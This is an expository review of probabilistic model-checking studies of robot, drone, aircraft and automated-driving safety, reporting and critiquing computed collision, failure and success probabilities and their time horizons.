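With a new 11 amp-hour battery and a 30% reserve, the probability of success was 1. Lowering the reserve to 25% reduced that probability to 0.91, or to 0.89 when the wind changed more often. In the steadier wind, the smaller reserve also cut the expected mission time from 4,700 to 3,886 minutes. A little of that reduction came from counting missions that ended early because the battery ran out.

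The success probability of 1 accounts only for the risk of running out of charge. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that every action should have some chance of failing, and give 10⁻⁴ for a landing as an example, but they set all these chances to zero. With the 30% reserve, the drone recharges about 43 times on average, so it lands about 44 times. At 10⁻⁴ per landing, the probability of at least one failed landing would be about 0.4% per mission. That is much lower than the 9% risk of running out of charge with a 25% reserve, but higher than the same risk with a 30% reserve.

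A bigger battery can make the drone more likely to fail. The probability of success generally rises with capacity but dips between about 12 and 13 amp-hours, because with slightly more charge the drone sometimes attempts another inspection before going home. In one failed mission, a drone with a 12.8 amp-hour battery had recharged 22 times, losing a little capacity each time. It flew to a far corner and the wind rose, but its predicted charge was still above the 30% reserve, so it made the inspection. It got back to base but did not have enough charge to land.

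Simpler battery models, with a constant voltage and no loss of capacity, did not show this dip. A designer using one of these models could choose a larger battery to make the drone safer and instead make it less safe. Zhao and colleagues found that increasing the reserve removes the dip.

*PRO-SPECT* (2026) plans missions for a drone supported by a ground vehicle, which recharges it and carries it between take-off and landing sites. The planner minimizes the expected mission time, subject to a user-supplied limit on the probability that the drone ever has to fly longer than its battery allows. This requirement is a bounded safety property whose horizon is the whole mission.

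Simulation is an alternative for questions about a whole fleet. *Robust Fleet Sizing for Multi-UAV Inspection Missions under Synchronized Replacement Demand* (2026) simulates 1,000 missions for each fleet size. A mission fails if a drone ever needs replacing when no spare is ready. A fleet is large enough if its success probability exceeds 95% with 95% confidence. To allow for sampling error, about 96% of the simulated missions have to succeed.

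### A vessel crossing another's path

The studies described above involve no other traffic. In *Verifying Collision Avoidance Behaviours for Unmanned Surface Vehicles using Probabilistic Model Checking*, Lu, Niu and colleagues (2016) considered an unmanned boat whose route crosses another vessel's. The boat can speed up and pass first, slow down and pass second, or steer away. Lu and colleagues modelled each maneuver as a probabilistic timed automaton, which is like an MDP with continuously running clocks. For instance, a modeller can specify that an action takes between 3 and 5 minutes without saying how likely each duration is.

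They drew the automata for the crossing but reported no collision probability for any of the three maneuvers. They computed probabilities only for a simpler example, in which the boat crosses a small grid with one blocked square. The boat usually moves as intended, but sometimes drifts sideways or stays where it is. The probability of reaching the goal is 0.05184 within 15 minutes and 0.84134 within 30.

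These figures have a clear horizon in clock time, but they measure whether the boat arrives on time, not whether it avoids a collision. In the model, the boat cannot enter the blocked square, so it cannot hit the obstacle. Lu and colleagues also don't specify whether 0.84134 is a minimum or a maximum probability. The two could be quite different because travel times can vary freely within a range.

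### Aircraft 40 seconds from a collision

The most detailed collision probabilities come from work on ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Most of this work concerns aircraft with pilots on board, but the methods also apply to unmanned ones. ACAS X was designed to replace TCAS, an older system whose fixed rules worked poorly when pilots responded unexpectedly, as they did before two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as TCAS's successor in September 2018. In large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS.

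A near mid-air collision normally means that two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, as defined in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021). *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) used a simpler definition. The encounter starts 40 seconds before the two aircraft reach the same horizontal position, and a near mid-air collision occurs if they are within 100 feet of each other vertically when they reach that position.

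An encounter lasts 40 seconds and the system updates its advice once a second, so it has 40 steps. The query is P=? [ F NMAC ], where NMAC stands for near mid-air collision. As with the Glasgow drone, the formula has no time limit, but the model has one because the encounter ends after the last step.

From the worst starting position, the probability was 6.92 × 10⁻⁴. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou noticed that the most likely collisions involved a pilot who reacted late. In their model, a pilot first told to climb or descend has a one in six chance each second of starting to do so, for an average delay of 5 seconds. When they considered only cases in which the pilot always reacts at once, the highest probability fell to 2.30 × 10⁻⁸, about 30,000 times lower. Nearly all of the computed risk therefore depends on how quickly pilots are assumed to react.

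They also looked for situations in which the system gives no advice even though the probability of a near mid-air collision is above 10%. Such situations exist in the last 12 seconds or so, when the aircraft are at nearly the same height. However, the probability of reaching one was at most 0.3% from any starting position.

The result also depends on how finely the model divides heights and climbing rates. Averaged over starting positions, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 4.85 × 10⁻⁴ on a coarse grid and 2.90 × 10⁻⁴ on a much finer one. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou then simulated almost 39 million encounters without a grid and obtained a 95% confidence interval of 2.48 to 2.58 × 10⁻⁴. The coarse model had overestimated the risk by a factor of nearly two. Overestimating is the safer error, but they caution that a coarse model isn't guaranteed to err in that direction.

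All these probabilities are per encounter, and von Essen and Giannakopoulou chose starting positions that made a collision likely. Aviation authorities usually express their targets as risk per flight hour, which also depends on how often such encounters happen. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes how researchers build more realistic encounter models by finding close encounters in radar records, extracting variables that describe them, and fitting a probability distribution to those variables.

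### Why PRISM was not enough for ACAS X

ACAS X chooses its advice from a large table of precomputed values, interpolating when the aircraft's situation falls between entries. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou started with existing model checkers, but these could not express the interpolation. The researchers also needed a way to load finished tables for checking.

The size of the models was another obstacle. The published controller has 4.8 million states, and a version with a grid five times finer in every dimension has 536 million. PRISM loaded a simplified model without interpolation, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou gave up on the analysis after 10 minutes because PRISM had still not converted the model into the form it needed. The tools available then could not spread the work over several processors.

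Their own program takes advantage of the short, fixed horizon by keeping only the previous round's probabilities in memory, which cuts memory use to one fortieth. It also recalculates transition probabilities as needed instead of storing them. It runs almost nine times faster on 12 processor cores than on one. Comparing many possible controllers took about two days instead of more than a month.

A second group also developed its own method. *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016) uses a Markov chain to compute the probability of a chosen event from every state and the sequence of states most likely to lead to it. The sequence is often more useful to a designer than the probability because it shows what went wrong.

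### Controllers that learn

A neural network can't be checked input by input, the way a table can be checked entry by entry, because it can receive infinitely many inputs. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, developed a method that avoids this problem and tested it on networks loosely based on ACAS X. They divide the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell, a verification tool lists every action the network might choose within it. The model checker then assumes that the network takes the worst of these actions and that every random outcome leads to the worst cell it could reach.

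The computed probability can therefore be too high but not too low, if the model of the aircraft's motion is right. If the cells are too large, the probability can be too high to be useful. Katz and colleagues reduce this overestimate by splitting the cells where the network could choose more than one action and leaving the others large.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses decision trees that imitate the learned policies of a team of agents, and checks them in PRISM against 18 properties. One is P≤0.01 [ F collision ], where a collision means that two agents occupy the same position. Unlike the Glasgow and wind-farm studies, the paper sets a numerical limit on the probability of a dangerous event, and it attributes the 1% to guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration. The formula has no time limit. The result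 applies to the decision trees, and carries over to the original policies only if the trees imitate them closely enough.

*ScenicProver* (2025) uses simulation to find a lower limit on the probability that a drone stays inside a corridor, at least 1 meter from the wall and floor. The limits on the drone's sensor errors assume particular conditions, including a horizontal wind of no more than 6 meters per second for its camera-based navigation.

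None of the PRISM drone models above includes people on the ground. *PRREACH* (2025) accounts for them without using a model checker. It calculates the region a drone could reach, for example with a damaged rotor, and compares it with a map of population density. If the risk to people is too high, it changes the drone's controls just enough to steer it away from crowded areas.

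## What have studies of assistive and collaborative robots computed?

Studies of assistive and collaborative robots have mostly computed the probability that the robot completes the task or gives up. This is easier than computing a safety property that specifies how much force or pain is too much. These robots need such a property because contact is part of the task when a robot dresses someone or hands them a tool. Limiting the probability of contact is therefore not enough, as it might be for a drone, which can usually stay away from people.

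### Helping someone into a jacket

*Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) models a robot arm that helps a person put on a garment such as a jacket. The main hazard is a snag, when the fabric catches and the robot keeps pulling.

Their Markov chain has ten task states. During normal dressing, the robot may notice a potential snag or miss it, and a missed snag leads to a state called undetected escalation. After noticing a snag, the robot can keep monitoring it or start a recovery by asking the person for help or trying to free the garment itself. Dressing resumes if the recovery works, and the robot aborts the task if it fails. The other states cover completed dressing and the arm's return to its home position.

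This is a parametric Markov chain, meaning that some of its probabilities are symbols instead of numbers, so the model checker returns a formula. For the delivery robot in the first section, with a collision probability of q and an arrival probability of a in each step, the probability of ever colliding is q/(q + a). With q = 0.002 and a = 0.1, this gives 0.0196, as before. If the building gets busier and q doubles, the robot can calculate its new risk, 0.0385, from the formula without running the model checker again.

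The dressing robot updates its probabilities from its sensors and from what the user tells it. After k observations, the new estimate is

p = c₀/(c₀ + k) · p₀ + k/(c₀ + k) · (weighted average of the observations),

where p₀ is the initial estimate and c₀ sets how much weight it gets. Each observation is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and older observations count for less. As an invented example, suppose that p₀ is 0.1, c₀ is 10, and the robot sees 4 snags in 10 equally weighted observations. The new estimate is halfway between 0.1 and 0.4, or 0.25.

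### Requirements for the dressing robot

Rafiq and colleagues derived five requirements from an earlier hazard analysis.

| Aim | Requirement | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely abort | P≤0.1 [ F abort ] | None |
| Usually finish | P≥0.9 [ F complete ] | None |
| Limit the cost of missed snags | 10 · P=? [ F undetected escalation ] ≤ a limit with no stated value | None |
| Recover from snags | Maximize 10 · P=? [ F snag mitigated ] | None |
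| Finish on time | P≥0.95 [ F≤T complete ] | T, the time allowed for the movement |

Only the last requirement has a horizon in its formula. The software that produced the formulas, PRISM combined with PARAM, could handle only the probability of eventually reaching a state. Rafiq and colleagues therefore left the timed requirement to simulation, but they report no result for it. A formula with a horizon is mathematically possible, like the one in the first section for the delivery robot's collisions within k steps. A modeller can also put a deadline in the model itself, as the Glasgow drone researchers did.

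The limit on aborting is not really a safety requirement. The robot aborts to avoid pulling harder on a stuck sleeve, and it could meet the limit by never aborting.

While dressing someone, the robot substitutes its latest estimates into the formulas and becomes more cautious if a risk is too high. Rafiq and colleagues give the example of the robot yielding to the person's movements or aborting when the escalation risk exceeds 0.5. This trigger is much looser than the first requirement. An escalation risk of 0.3 would not set it off, but would mean an abort probability of at least 0.3, three times the requirement's limit, because undetected escalation always ends in an abort in the published PRISM code.

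### What the dressing formulas give

The results are heat maps that show how each probability varies with two parameters. For undetected escalation, the formula is equivalent to

P = (99 − 98p₂ − 100p₂p₃) / (100 − 88p₂),

where p₂ is the probability in each step of detecting a potential snag and p₃ is the probability that the robot then keeps monitoring without acting. If the robot never detects a snag, P is 0.99. Rafiq and colleagues mark 0.5 as the safety threshold and 0.8 as critical, and conclude that better detection greatly reduces the risk.

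The formula supports that conclusion, but not their view that a low p₃ is safer, because raising p₃ lowers P. P falls because the dressing movement lasts only two steps in the settings they list, and a robot still monitoring a snag at the end counts as having finished. In the formula, only one step in ten passes without a potential snag, so p₂ cannot exceed 0.9. With p₂ = 0.9 and p₃ = 0, P is 0.52, which is still above the safety threshold.

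A second map multiplies the same probability by a cost of 10 and marks any result of 0.3 or more as an alert, so alerts start at a probability of 0.03. An escalation risk of 0.2 is therefore safe on the first map but an alert on the second.

With the values Rafiq and colleagues used for the reward map, a strong human helper can make up for a weak robot in recovering from snags. They report that the reverse is also true, but with these values it is not. Their formula gives a probability of successful mitigation of 0.68 if human help always works and the robot's own attempts always fail. If the robot's attempts always work and human help always fails, the probability is 0.32, because the robot rarely chooses to free the garment itself.

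The study gives no results for aborting or finishing, but the model is small enough to work these out by hand. Take the same values and suppose that both kinds of recovery always work when the robot tries them. One pass through the dressing movement then ends in completion with probability 0.19, in undetected escalation with probability 0.18, and in the recovery procedure with probability 0.63. The recovery procedure aborts 30% of the time, because the robot sometimes tries neither method, and otherwise dressing starts again. The probability of an abort is

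(0.18 + 0.63 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.63 × 0.7) ≈ 0.66,

compared with a limit of 0.1. The same robot finishes with probability 1, easily meeting the requirement of 0.9. After an abort the model can start a new attempt, and without a horizon, the formula counts success after any number of failures.

By contrast, the timed requirement can be impossible to meet. In the published code, the robot has to use all the steps allowed for the movement and then one more to enter the "complete" state, so if T equals the number of allowed steps, the probability of finishing within T is always 0. These results reflect settings chosen to illustrate a method, and a real dressing robot would presumably snag far less often.

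### How close these events come to injury

The Markov chain has no state for pain or excessive force. A companion study of the robot's basic controls, *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025), covers both. It classes forces up to 15 newtons as normal, 15 to 35 as a potential snag and above 35 as hazardous. When the force is hazardous, the robot pauses and asks the user to choose between helping, letting it try to recover, and aborting. If the user reports pain, the robot slows down, and it aborts if the pain continues.

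The limits come from 28 trials in which an occupational therapist pulled a sleeve onto the arms of seven healthy volunteers, who held postures common after a stroke. The limits reflect what the volunteers found comfortable, and the researchers plan to refine them for elderly people and stroke patients. A bounded safety property could restrict the probability of exceeding the 35-newton limit during one dressing session. Because that limit is based on comfort, a further estimate would be needed to bound the probability of injury.

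Another model of robot-assisted dressing, in *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025), does have a horizon in clock time. They ask for the probability that the robot picks up the garment within 90 seconds, because a long session may distress the user. The query is P=? [ F[0,90] success ], with no probability bound. To show how the robot's picking rate can be estimated, they list example durations, beginning with 47, 92 and 61. If these are seconds and their average of 67 is typical, the probability is at most 1 − e^(−90/67), or about 0.74, even if every attempt succeeds.

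That probability is an input to a model of the whole session, which has no time limit. The robot chooses between dressing quickly and slowly without knowing for certain whether the user is content. A session fails if the robot cannot pick up the garment or the user refuses another attempt. The session can succeed even if the user is unhappy throughout.

### Prompting people with dementia

Ma's master's thesis, *Modelling with PRISM of Intelligent System* (2008), modelled COACH, which prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands but never touches them. Ma used PRISM to compute the probability of finishing within a given number of steps, with no required minimum. Without prompts, users with low, medium and high awareness took an average of 49.6, 19.9 and 13.6 steps. Ma capped the model's clock at 50 steps for most experiments, so many users with low awareness would not have finished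 by then.

Ma also designed a similar system for changing from pyjamas into a shirt and jacket. Each range in the table runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any prompting policy can produce.

| User's awareness | User's responsiveness | Finishes within 5 steps | Ever makes a wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.454–0.660 | 0.401–0.578 |
| High | Low | 0.629–0.855 | 0.224–0.431 |
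| Low | High | 0.454–0.760 | 0.312–0.578 |
| High | High | 0.629–0.941 | 0.123–0.431 |

Good prompting raises the probability of finishing on time by about 0.31 for responsive users and by 0.21 to 0.23 for unresponsive ones. Ma had little data on real users and assumed how they would behave. A wrong move, such as putting the jacket on over the pyjamas, is among the least harmful events in these studies.

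### Handing over an object

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) compared a PRISM model with a simulation and a physical robot. The robot, BERT 2, picks up an object and holds it out to a person. It should let go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. Webster and colleagues required at least 95% of handovers to succeed in a factory and at least 60% in a research laboratory.

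The three methods gave different success rates at first. PRISM calculated a rate very close to 100%, because the robot could keep checking its sensors for up to 100 seconds and the model contained no other cause of failure. In the simulation, the robot succeeded in only 80 of 100 attempts because it often dropped the object. Ten volunteers then did ten handovers each with the real robot, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. In two of the failures the robot did not keep hold of the object, and in the other ten its sensors missed the person's pull or hand.

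Webster and colleagues used these results to correct both models. The simulation then succeeded in 439 of 500 attempts (87.8%). Adding the measured sensor error rates to the PRISM model made almost no difference at first, because the modelled robot could still try again after a bad reading. Limiting each sensor to one reading per handover lowered the model's success rate to 90.0%. Adding grip failures lowered it to 88.2%, and adding a software crash found in the simulation lowered it to 88.0%.

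The final agreement is less impressive than it looks. PRISM's answer is now just the product of four success rates:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880.

The first three come from the same 100 handovers that the model is supposed to match. A fresh set of handovers would have been a real test of its predictions. With only 100 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 93%. Anywhere in that range, the robot would still meet the laboratory requirement but not the factory one.

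The initial disagreement was more useful because it showed that the first PRISM model omitted dropped objects and treated repeated sensor readings as independent. Someone using that model alone would have approved the robot for factory use.

A failed handover means that the person does not receive the object properly, which is usually a nuisance. The requirements closer to injury were harder to check:

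- The robot must not let go if the person is not ready. PRISM gave a probability of 1, but its model assumed that the person was always ready. The volunteers always were too, so the physical tests never covered this case.
- The robot must start at a restricted speed. It broke this rule in 20 of 98 physical tests and 63 of 500 simulated ones. PRISM could not check it because the model did not include speed.
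- The robot's hand must move at less than 250 millimeters per second within 10 centimeters of a person. It did so in all 90 physical tests that covered this rule. The simulated robot never came that close to the person, and PRISM could not check this rule either.

Another requirement gives the robot 2 seconds to try to release the object once the sensors indicate that the person is ready. The formula for the 95% success rate has no time horizon, although the model's 100-second timeout limits how long the robot can wait.

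### A factory robot that can slow down or stop

*Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot* (Stefanakos, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) uses PRISM to design a controller for a robot that shares a workshop with a human operator. The robot, an arm on a mobile base, carries parts between machines. The operator programs one machine and steps in if the robot fails to load another.

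The controller's options for reducing risk come from ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work alongside people. The specification describes four techniques: stopping when a person is near, letting a person guide the robot by hand, adjusting speed and distance, and limiting power and force. The controller uses all but hand guiding. When it detects a hazard while the robot is moving, it makes the robot stop, slow down or take another route. Each option has a delay and a risk score.

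| Response while moving | Delay | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 20 | 0 |
| Take another route | 15 | 1 |
| Slow down | 13 | 2 |

The controller chooses among the options at random, with probabilities that the designer sets. Some mixtures are poor compromises. For example, stopping half the time and slowing down the other half gives an average delay of 16.5 and an average risk score of 1, which is worse than always taking another route.

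Stefanakos and colleagues tried 456,976 combinations of these probabilities, which took just under an hour. For each, PRISM computed the expected total delay and total risk score for one run of the process. They kept only the combinations on the Pareto front between delay and risk.

The horizon is therefore one complete production run, but the formulas, R=? [ F done ] for risk and for delay, set no limit on either. Stefanakos and colleagues describe keeping risk below a threshold but give no number for it. Even with a limit, the risk formula would not be a bounded probabilistic safety property, because the risk score is not a probability. A total of 0.2 could mean a 20% chance of an event that scores 1 or a 10% chance of one that scores 2, and neither score corresponds to a particular injury. The team assumed the hazard probabilities, although they suggest measuring them with cameras or wearable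 sensors.

They tested one of the resulting controllers in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the workshop. The controller ordered the robot to stop when the operator came too close and let it continue after the operator left. According to the log, the operator was beside the robot 14 seconds before the stop order, but the robot was idle during that time. The test was a single run, so it can show that the controller sends the right commands but not how often someone would be hurt.

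## What have studies of automated driving computed?

Driving studies can use a crash as the bad event because a car, unlike a dressing robot, should never touch a person or another car. The causes they model include human error, poor software decisions, overlooked hazards and failed hardware.

### A driver approaching a slower car

*Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska, 2019) models a human driver on a 500-meter stretch of two-lane highway. The driver model comes from ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thinking that includes weaknesses such as fading memory and limited motor skills.

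The simulated driver steers and accelerates by fixed rules, and only the decision whether to change lanes involves chance. The driver is more likely to pull out when the time gap to the vehicle ahead is shorter, and the driver's estimate of the distance contains a random error. Eiras and colleagues simulated each lane change in advance and stored it as a single transition, recording whether the cars collided during it. This kept the Markov chain small enough for PRISM.

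In one study's main example, the driver is traveling at 25 meters per second, 50 meters behind a vehicle traveling at 15 meters per second in the same lane. If neither changes speed or lane, they collide after 5 seconds. PRISM computed a crash probability of 0.489.

Eiras and colleagues then added an assistance system that can suggest changing lanes, staying in lane or slowing down, and can make small corrections to the steering and acceleration. Drivers do not always take advice, so the model includes a responsiveness γ between 0 and 1. If a driver would have changed lanes with probability p, a suggestion to do so raises the probability to γ + (1 − γ)p. The assistance system's choices turn the Markov chain into an MDP, and the policy with the lowest risk reduces the crash probability to 0.242.

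Neither number is believable as a real crash rate, because drivers catch up with slower vehicles all the time and seldom hit them. Eiras and colleagues write that future work should validate the results against data. The comparison between the two numbers is more useful than either number alone, and the assistance system also lowered the crash probability across 100 randomly chosen scenarios. However, these results only show that the system helps this particular simulated driver.

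The crash property, P=? [ F crash ], has no time limit, but the model ends after 500 meters of road, which limits the time indirectly. A car that keeps going at 25 meters per second covers that distance in 20 seconds, and one stuck behind the slower vehicle takes about 30. On a longer road, a driver still stuck at 500 meters would have more chances to pull out at the wrong moment, so the crash probability could only stay the same or rise.

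The second property does contain a time limit:

Pmax=? [ ¬crash U (x = 500 ∧ t ≤ 21) ].

Eiras and colleagues computed the highest probability of reaching the end of the road within 21 seconds without a crash. In the main example, a driver who stays safely behind the slower vehicle cannot arrive in time. They report this probability only as box plots for 100 random scenarios, in which the assistance system generally raised it.

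Neither property has a probability bound. One formula in the paper requires the probability of coming too close to another car to be below 0.001, but it only illustrates the notation. Cars that crash have also come too close, so the assisted driver's probability of coming too close in the main example would be at least 242 times that bound.

### A shield for automated parking

A shield checks a controller's actions while the system runs. It can remove risky actions before the controller chooses, or let the controller choose and then replace the action if it is too risky. *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis by Cano Córdoba (2025), describes a shield of the second kind for a car that parks itself among pedestrians. The car's controller learned by trial and error to follow a planned path, and the shield can override the controller's acceleration and braking but not its steering.

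The shield uses an MDP with two parts. To model the car, Cano Córdoba simulated a real vehicle in detail, taking 100 samples for each combination of pedal setting and speed range, and used the frequencies of the resulting speed changes as the MDP's transition probabilities.

The model treats the pedestrian as a Markov chain and, at each step, draws a new velocity in each direction from a normal distribution centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 2 meters per second for adults, 1 for elderly people and 3 for children. Modelled adults typically move at 2.8 meters per second, about twice walking pace, but they keep changing direction. If a step lasted half a second, they would typically be 4 meters from their starting point after 4 seconds, whereas someone walking straight ahead at 1.4 meters per second would have covered 5.6. The shield could therefore underestimate the danger from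 a person steadily crossing the car's path. Cano Córdoba acknowledges that the modelled pedestrians lack inertia, but argues that their low speeds make this less of a problem.

Each nearby pedestrian gets a separate shield, and the car may take only actions that all the shields allow. In theory, one shield could allow only braking and another only acceleration. This never happened in the tests, because hard braking is nearly always safe at parking speeds.

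### When the shield overrides the car

For each possible action, the model checker computes the probability of avoiding a collision over the next k steps if the car takes that action now and then drives as safely as it can. The shield allows the action if this probability is at least λ times the probability for the safest action available, where λ is between 0 and 1. Cano Córdoba computed these values with Tempest, a version of Storm adapted for building shields, and stored them in a table that the car can use while driving.

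The collision risk at which the shield intervenes therefore varies with the risk of the safest action. If the safest action carries no risk and λ is 0.95, the shield allows any action with a risk of up to 5%. If the safest action has a risk of 20%, the limit rises to 24%. An absolute limit of 5% would rule out every action in the second case, and the car would have to fall back on the safest one.

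This kind of rule is easy to misread. In one of the thesis's examples, λ is 0.5 and the safest action has a 10% collision risk. Cano Córdoba writes that an action is safe enough if it can avoid a collision with probability 20%, but the formula requires 45%. A rule that allowed at most twice the safest action's risk would require 80%.

Cano Córdoba does not give the values of λ, the horizon k or the step length used in the parking study, or explain how they were chosen. Readers therefore cannot tell at what collision risk the shield took over from the controller.

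Even a known threshold would not limit the risk of a whole trip. The shield evaluates each action as if the car will drive as safely as possible afterwards, but the controller may take another risk at the next step. Cano Córdoba proves this with a small example. Suppose λ is 0.99 and the car can either take a nearly safe way out or do something that causes a collision 1% of the time and otherwise returns it to the same position. The shield allows the second action every time. A controller that chooses it 100 times has a 63% chance of a collision.

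### Tests in a driving simulator

Cano Córdoba tested the shield in Prescan, a commercial driving simulator, with 20 arrangements of pedestrians. Each run lasted 20 seconds. The car had the shield, an automatic emergency brake, or both.

| Average over 20 runs | Emergency brake only | Both | Shield only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with emergency brake active | 19% | 8% | – |
| Use of brake pedal (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
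| Jerk, or change in acceleration (m/s³) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Distance to pedestrian (m) | 4.20 | 3.95 | 4.07 |
| Time to collision at current speed (s) | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

The shield gave a smoother ride than the emergency brake, though results varied a lot between runs. The shield showed no sign of being safer, since the car stayed slightly closer to pedestrians when using it. Cano Córdoba does not report the number of collisions, reasoning that every scenario would have ended in a collision without a safety system. Even with no collisions in 20 runs, the true collision rate in such scenarios could plausibly be as high as 14%.

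The thesis also covers shields that use no probabilities and assume that other road users will behave in the worst possible way. In CARLA, another driving simulator, these shields prevented every collision at an intersection, but they intervened earlier as the car's sensor delay grew. A probabilistic shield can be less cautious because it allows collisions that are sufficiently unlikely, but someone has to choose the acceptable probability.

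### Overlooked hazards at intersections

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) computed the probability that a car that sometimes fails to detect hazards has an accident within 9,100 hours of driving, slightly more than a year without a break. The study used the tool Möbius instead of PRISM or Storm, but computed the same kind of probability, from a continuous-time Markov chain. The parking shield, in contrast, has a short horizon and assumes that the pedestrians' positions are known.

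In the model, the car is always in one of eight states, depending on whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, driving faster or slower than 15 meters per second, and braking for a hazard or not. An accident can happen only while the car is braking for a hazard, and it counts as serious at the higher speed and minor at the lower. Popov and colleagues estimated how quickly cars move between these states from recordings of human drivers.

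| Only source of failure | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| Car overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0012 |
| Car overlooks 1 hazard in 10,000 | About 0.0001 | About 0.00012 |
| Driving decisions fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ | 0.012 | Just over 0.02 |

Making perception ten times more reliable thus makes accidents about ten times less likely. Judging by standard tests of image recognition, Popov and colleagues consider both perception failure rates very optimistic. They advise developers to improve perception first for fast driving between intersections, where overlooked hazards contributed most to serious accidents.

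The paper also concludes that driving decisions matter more than perception. This conclusion depends on an assumption in these runs that no accident can happen until the car has detected the hazard, which it always does eventually. If the car meets only 100 hazards an hour, it will overlook about 900 in 9,100 hours at the higher failure rate. The combined accident probability of 0.0022 then means that fewer than one overlooked hazard in 400,000 causes an accident. Yet the paper describes an undetected hazard as highly likely to cause one.

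Hazards are also too common in the model because Popov and colleagues derived each transition rate from how long cars took to make that transition and ignored how often they made it. For a car driving fast through an intersection without braking, 11% of the recorded transitions led to a braking state, compared with 59% under the published rates. If the failure rate of 10⁻⁵ is per hour, the computed accident probability also implies that the car spends about a third of its time braking for hazards, far more than a normal car would.

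How the modelled car compares with human drivers also depends on what "serious" means. At the average speed of 60 kilometers per hour that Popov and colleagues suggest, a probability of 0.012 in 9,100 hours is about one serious accident per 45 million kilometers. They write that their results compare unfavorably with human drivers, who by their figures go several million kilometers between injuries and hundreds of millions between deaths. The modelled car does worse than human drivers if serious accidents are fatal, but better if they only cause injuries.

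### Controllers that allow for perception errors

If designers know how often a perception system makes mistakes, they can choose a controller that allows for those mistakes. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for doing this with PRISM. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) also models perception errors, for emergency braking with a learned detector.

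Calinescu and colleagues start with a Markov chain in which perception is perfect. They then test the perception neural network on labelled examples and add its error rates to the model as transition probabilities. They also run a check on each prediction, such as whether the network is at least 80% confident, and let the controller respond differently to predictions that pass.

Their main example is a mobile robot that may meet another moving object on its way to the next waypoint. At each look, there is an 80% chance that the object is nearby, and if it is, a 25% chance that the two are on a collision course. The robot can go or wait and look again. Their test results are detailed enough to compare three simple rules by hand:

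| Rule | Collision probability | Average number of waits |
|---|---|---|
| Always go | 20% | 0 |
| Go if the network predicts no collision | 2.8% | 0.46 |
| Go only if that prediction also passes the confidence check | 1.2% | 0.81 |

Under the second and third rules, the robot also goes if nothing is nearby. The check more than halves the collision probability but makes the robot wait more. These calculations assume the network's mistakes are independent each time the robot looks. Repeated readings were not independent for the handover robot BERT 2, and if the same is true here, the real collision probabilities would be higher.

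Calinescu and colleagues require the robot to travel from one waypoint to the next without a collision with probability at least 0.9. They can accept such a loose bound because they assume that collisions only damage or delay the robot. However, the model covers only one such trip. A robot that exactly met the bound on each of ten trips would complete all ten without a collision only 35% of the time.

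The second example is a car that drives itself but may need the driver to take over. A neural network trained on data from human drivers classifies how attentive the driver is, and the controller tries to keep the driver attentive without being a nuisance. The requirements concern levels of risk and nuisance, not the probability of a crash.

### Hardware failures over a car's lifetime

Few studies of driving seem to have used Storm. Apart from the parking shield, the main example is *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues, 2019), a study with the carmaker BMW. It covers only the risk that failed hardware will make a car follow an unsafe path, not traffic or driving decisions.

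A fault tree shows which combinations of component failures cause a whole system to fail. Ghadhab and colleagues used dynamic fault trees, which can also represent backup components and the order in which parts fail. The model checker Storm converts each tree into a continuous-time Markov chain and computes the probability of a system failure within 10,000 hours of operation. Dividing that probability by 10,000 gives the average failure probability per hour.

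One study compared eight designs for a car's guidance system. Some run three copies of the software and follow the majority, and others switch to a simpler backup when the main system fails. The probability of failure over the car's lifetime was between 1.0% and 1.7% for seven designs. It was 6.0% for the eighth, which ran the main software and its backup on the same computer, so one fault could disable both.

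These results correspond to between 1.0 and 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. The strictest level of the car industry's functional safety standard allows 10⁻⁸, so even the best designs would exceed this limit by a factor of 100. Ghadhab and colleagues chose the component failure rates for illustration and state that these rates do not describe BMW's systems, so the results are not evidence about any real car.

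The study also calculated the risk of driving on for one hour, the length of a typical drive, after a first fault has reduced the car's functions. The probability that a car ever reaches this state and then fails within an hour was at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. Nearly all the remaining risk came from failures that occur without any such warning, so limiting how long people may drive after a first fault would not bring these designs close to the standard.

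## How were the time horizons chosen?

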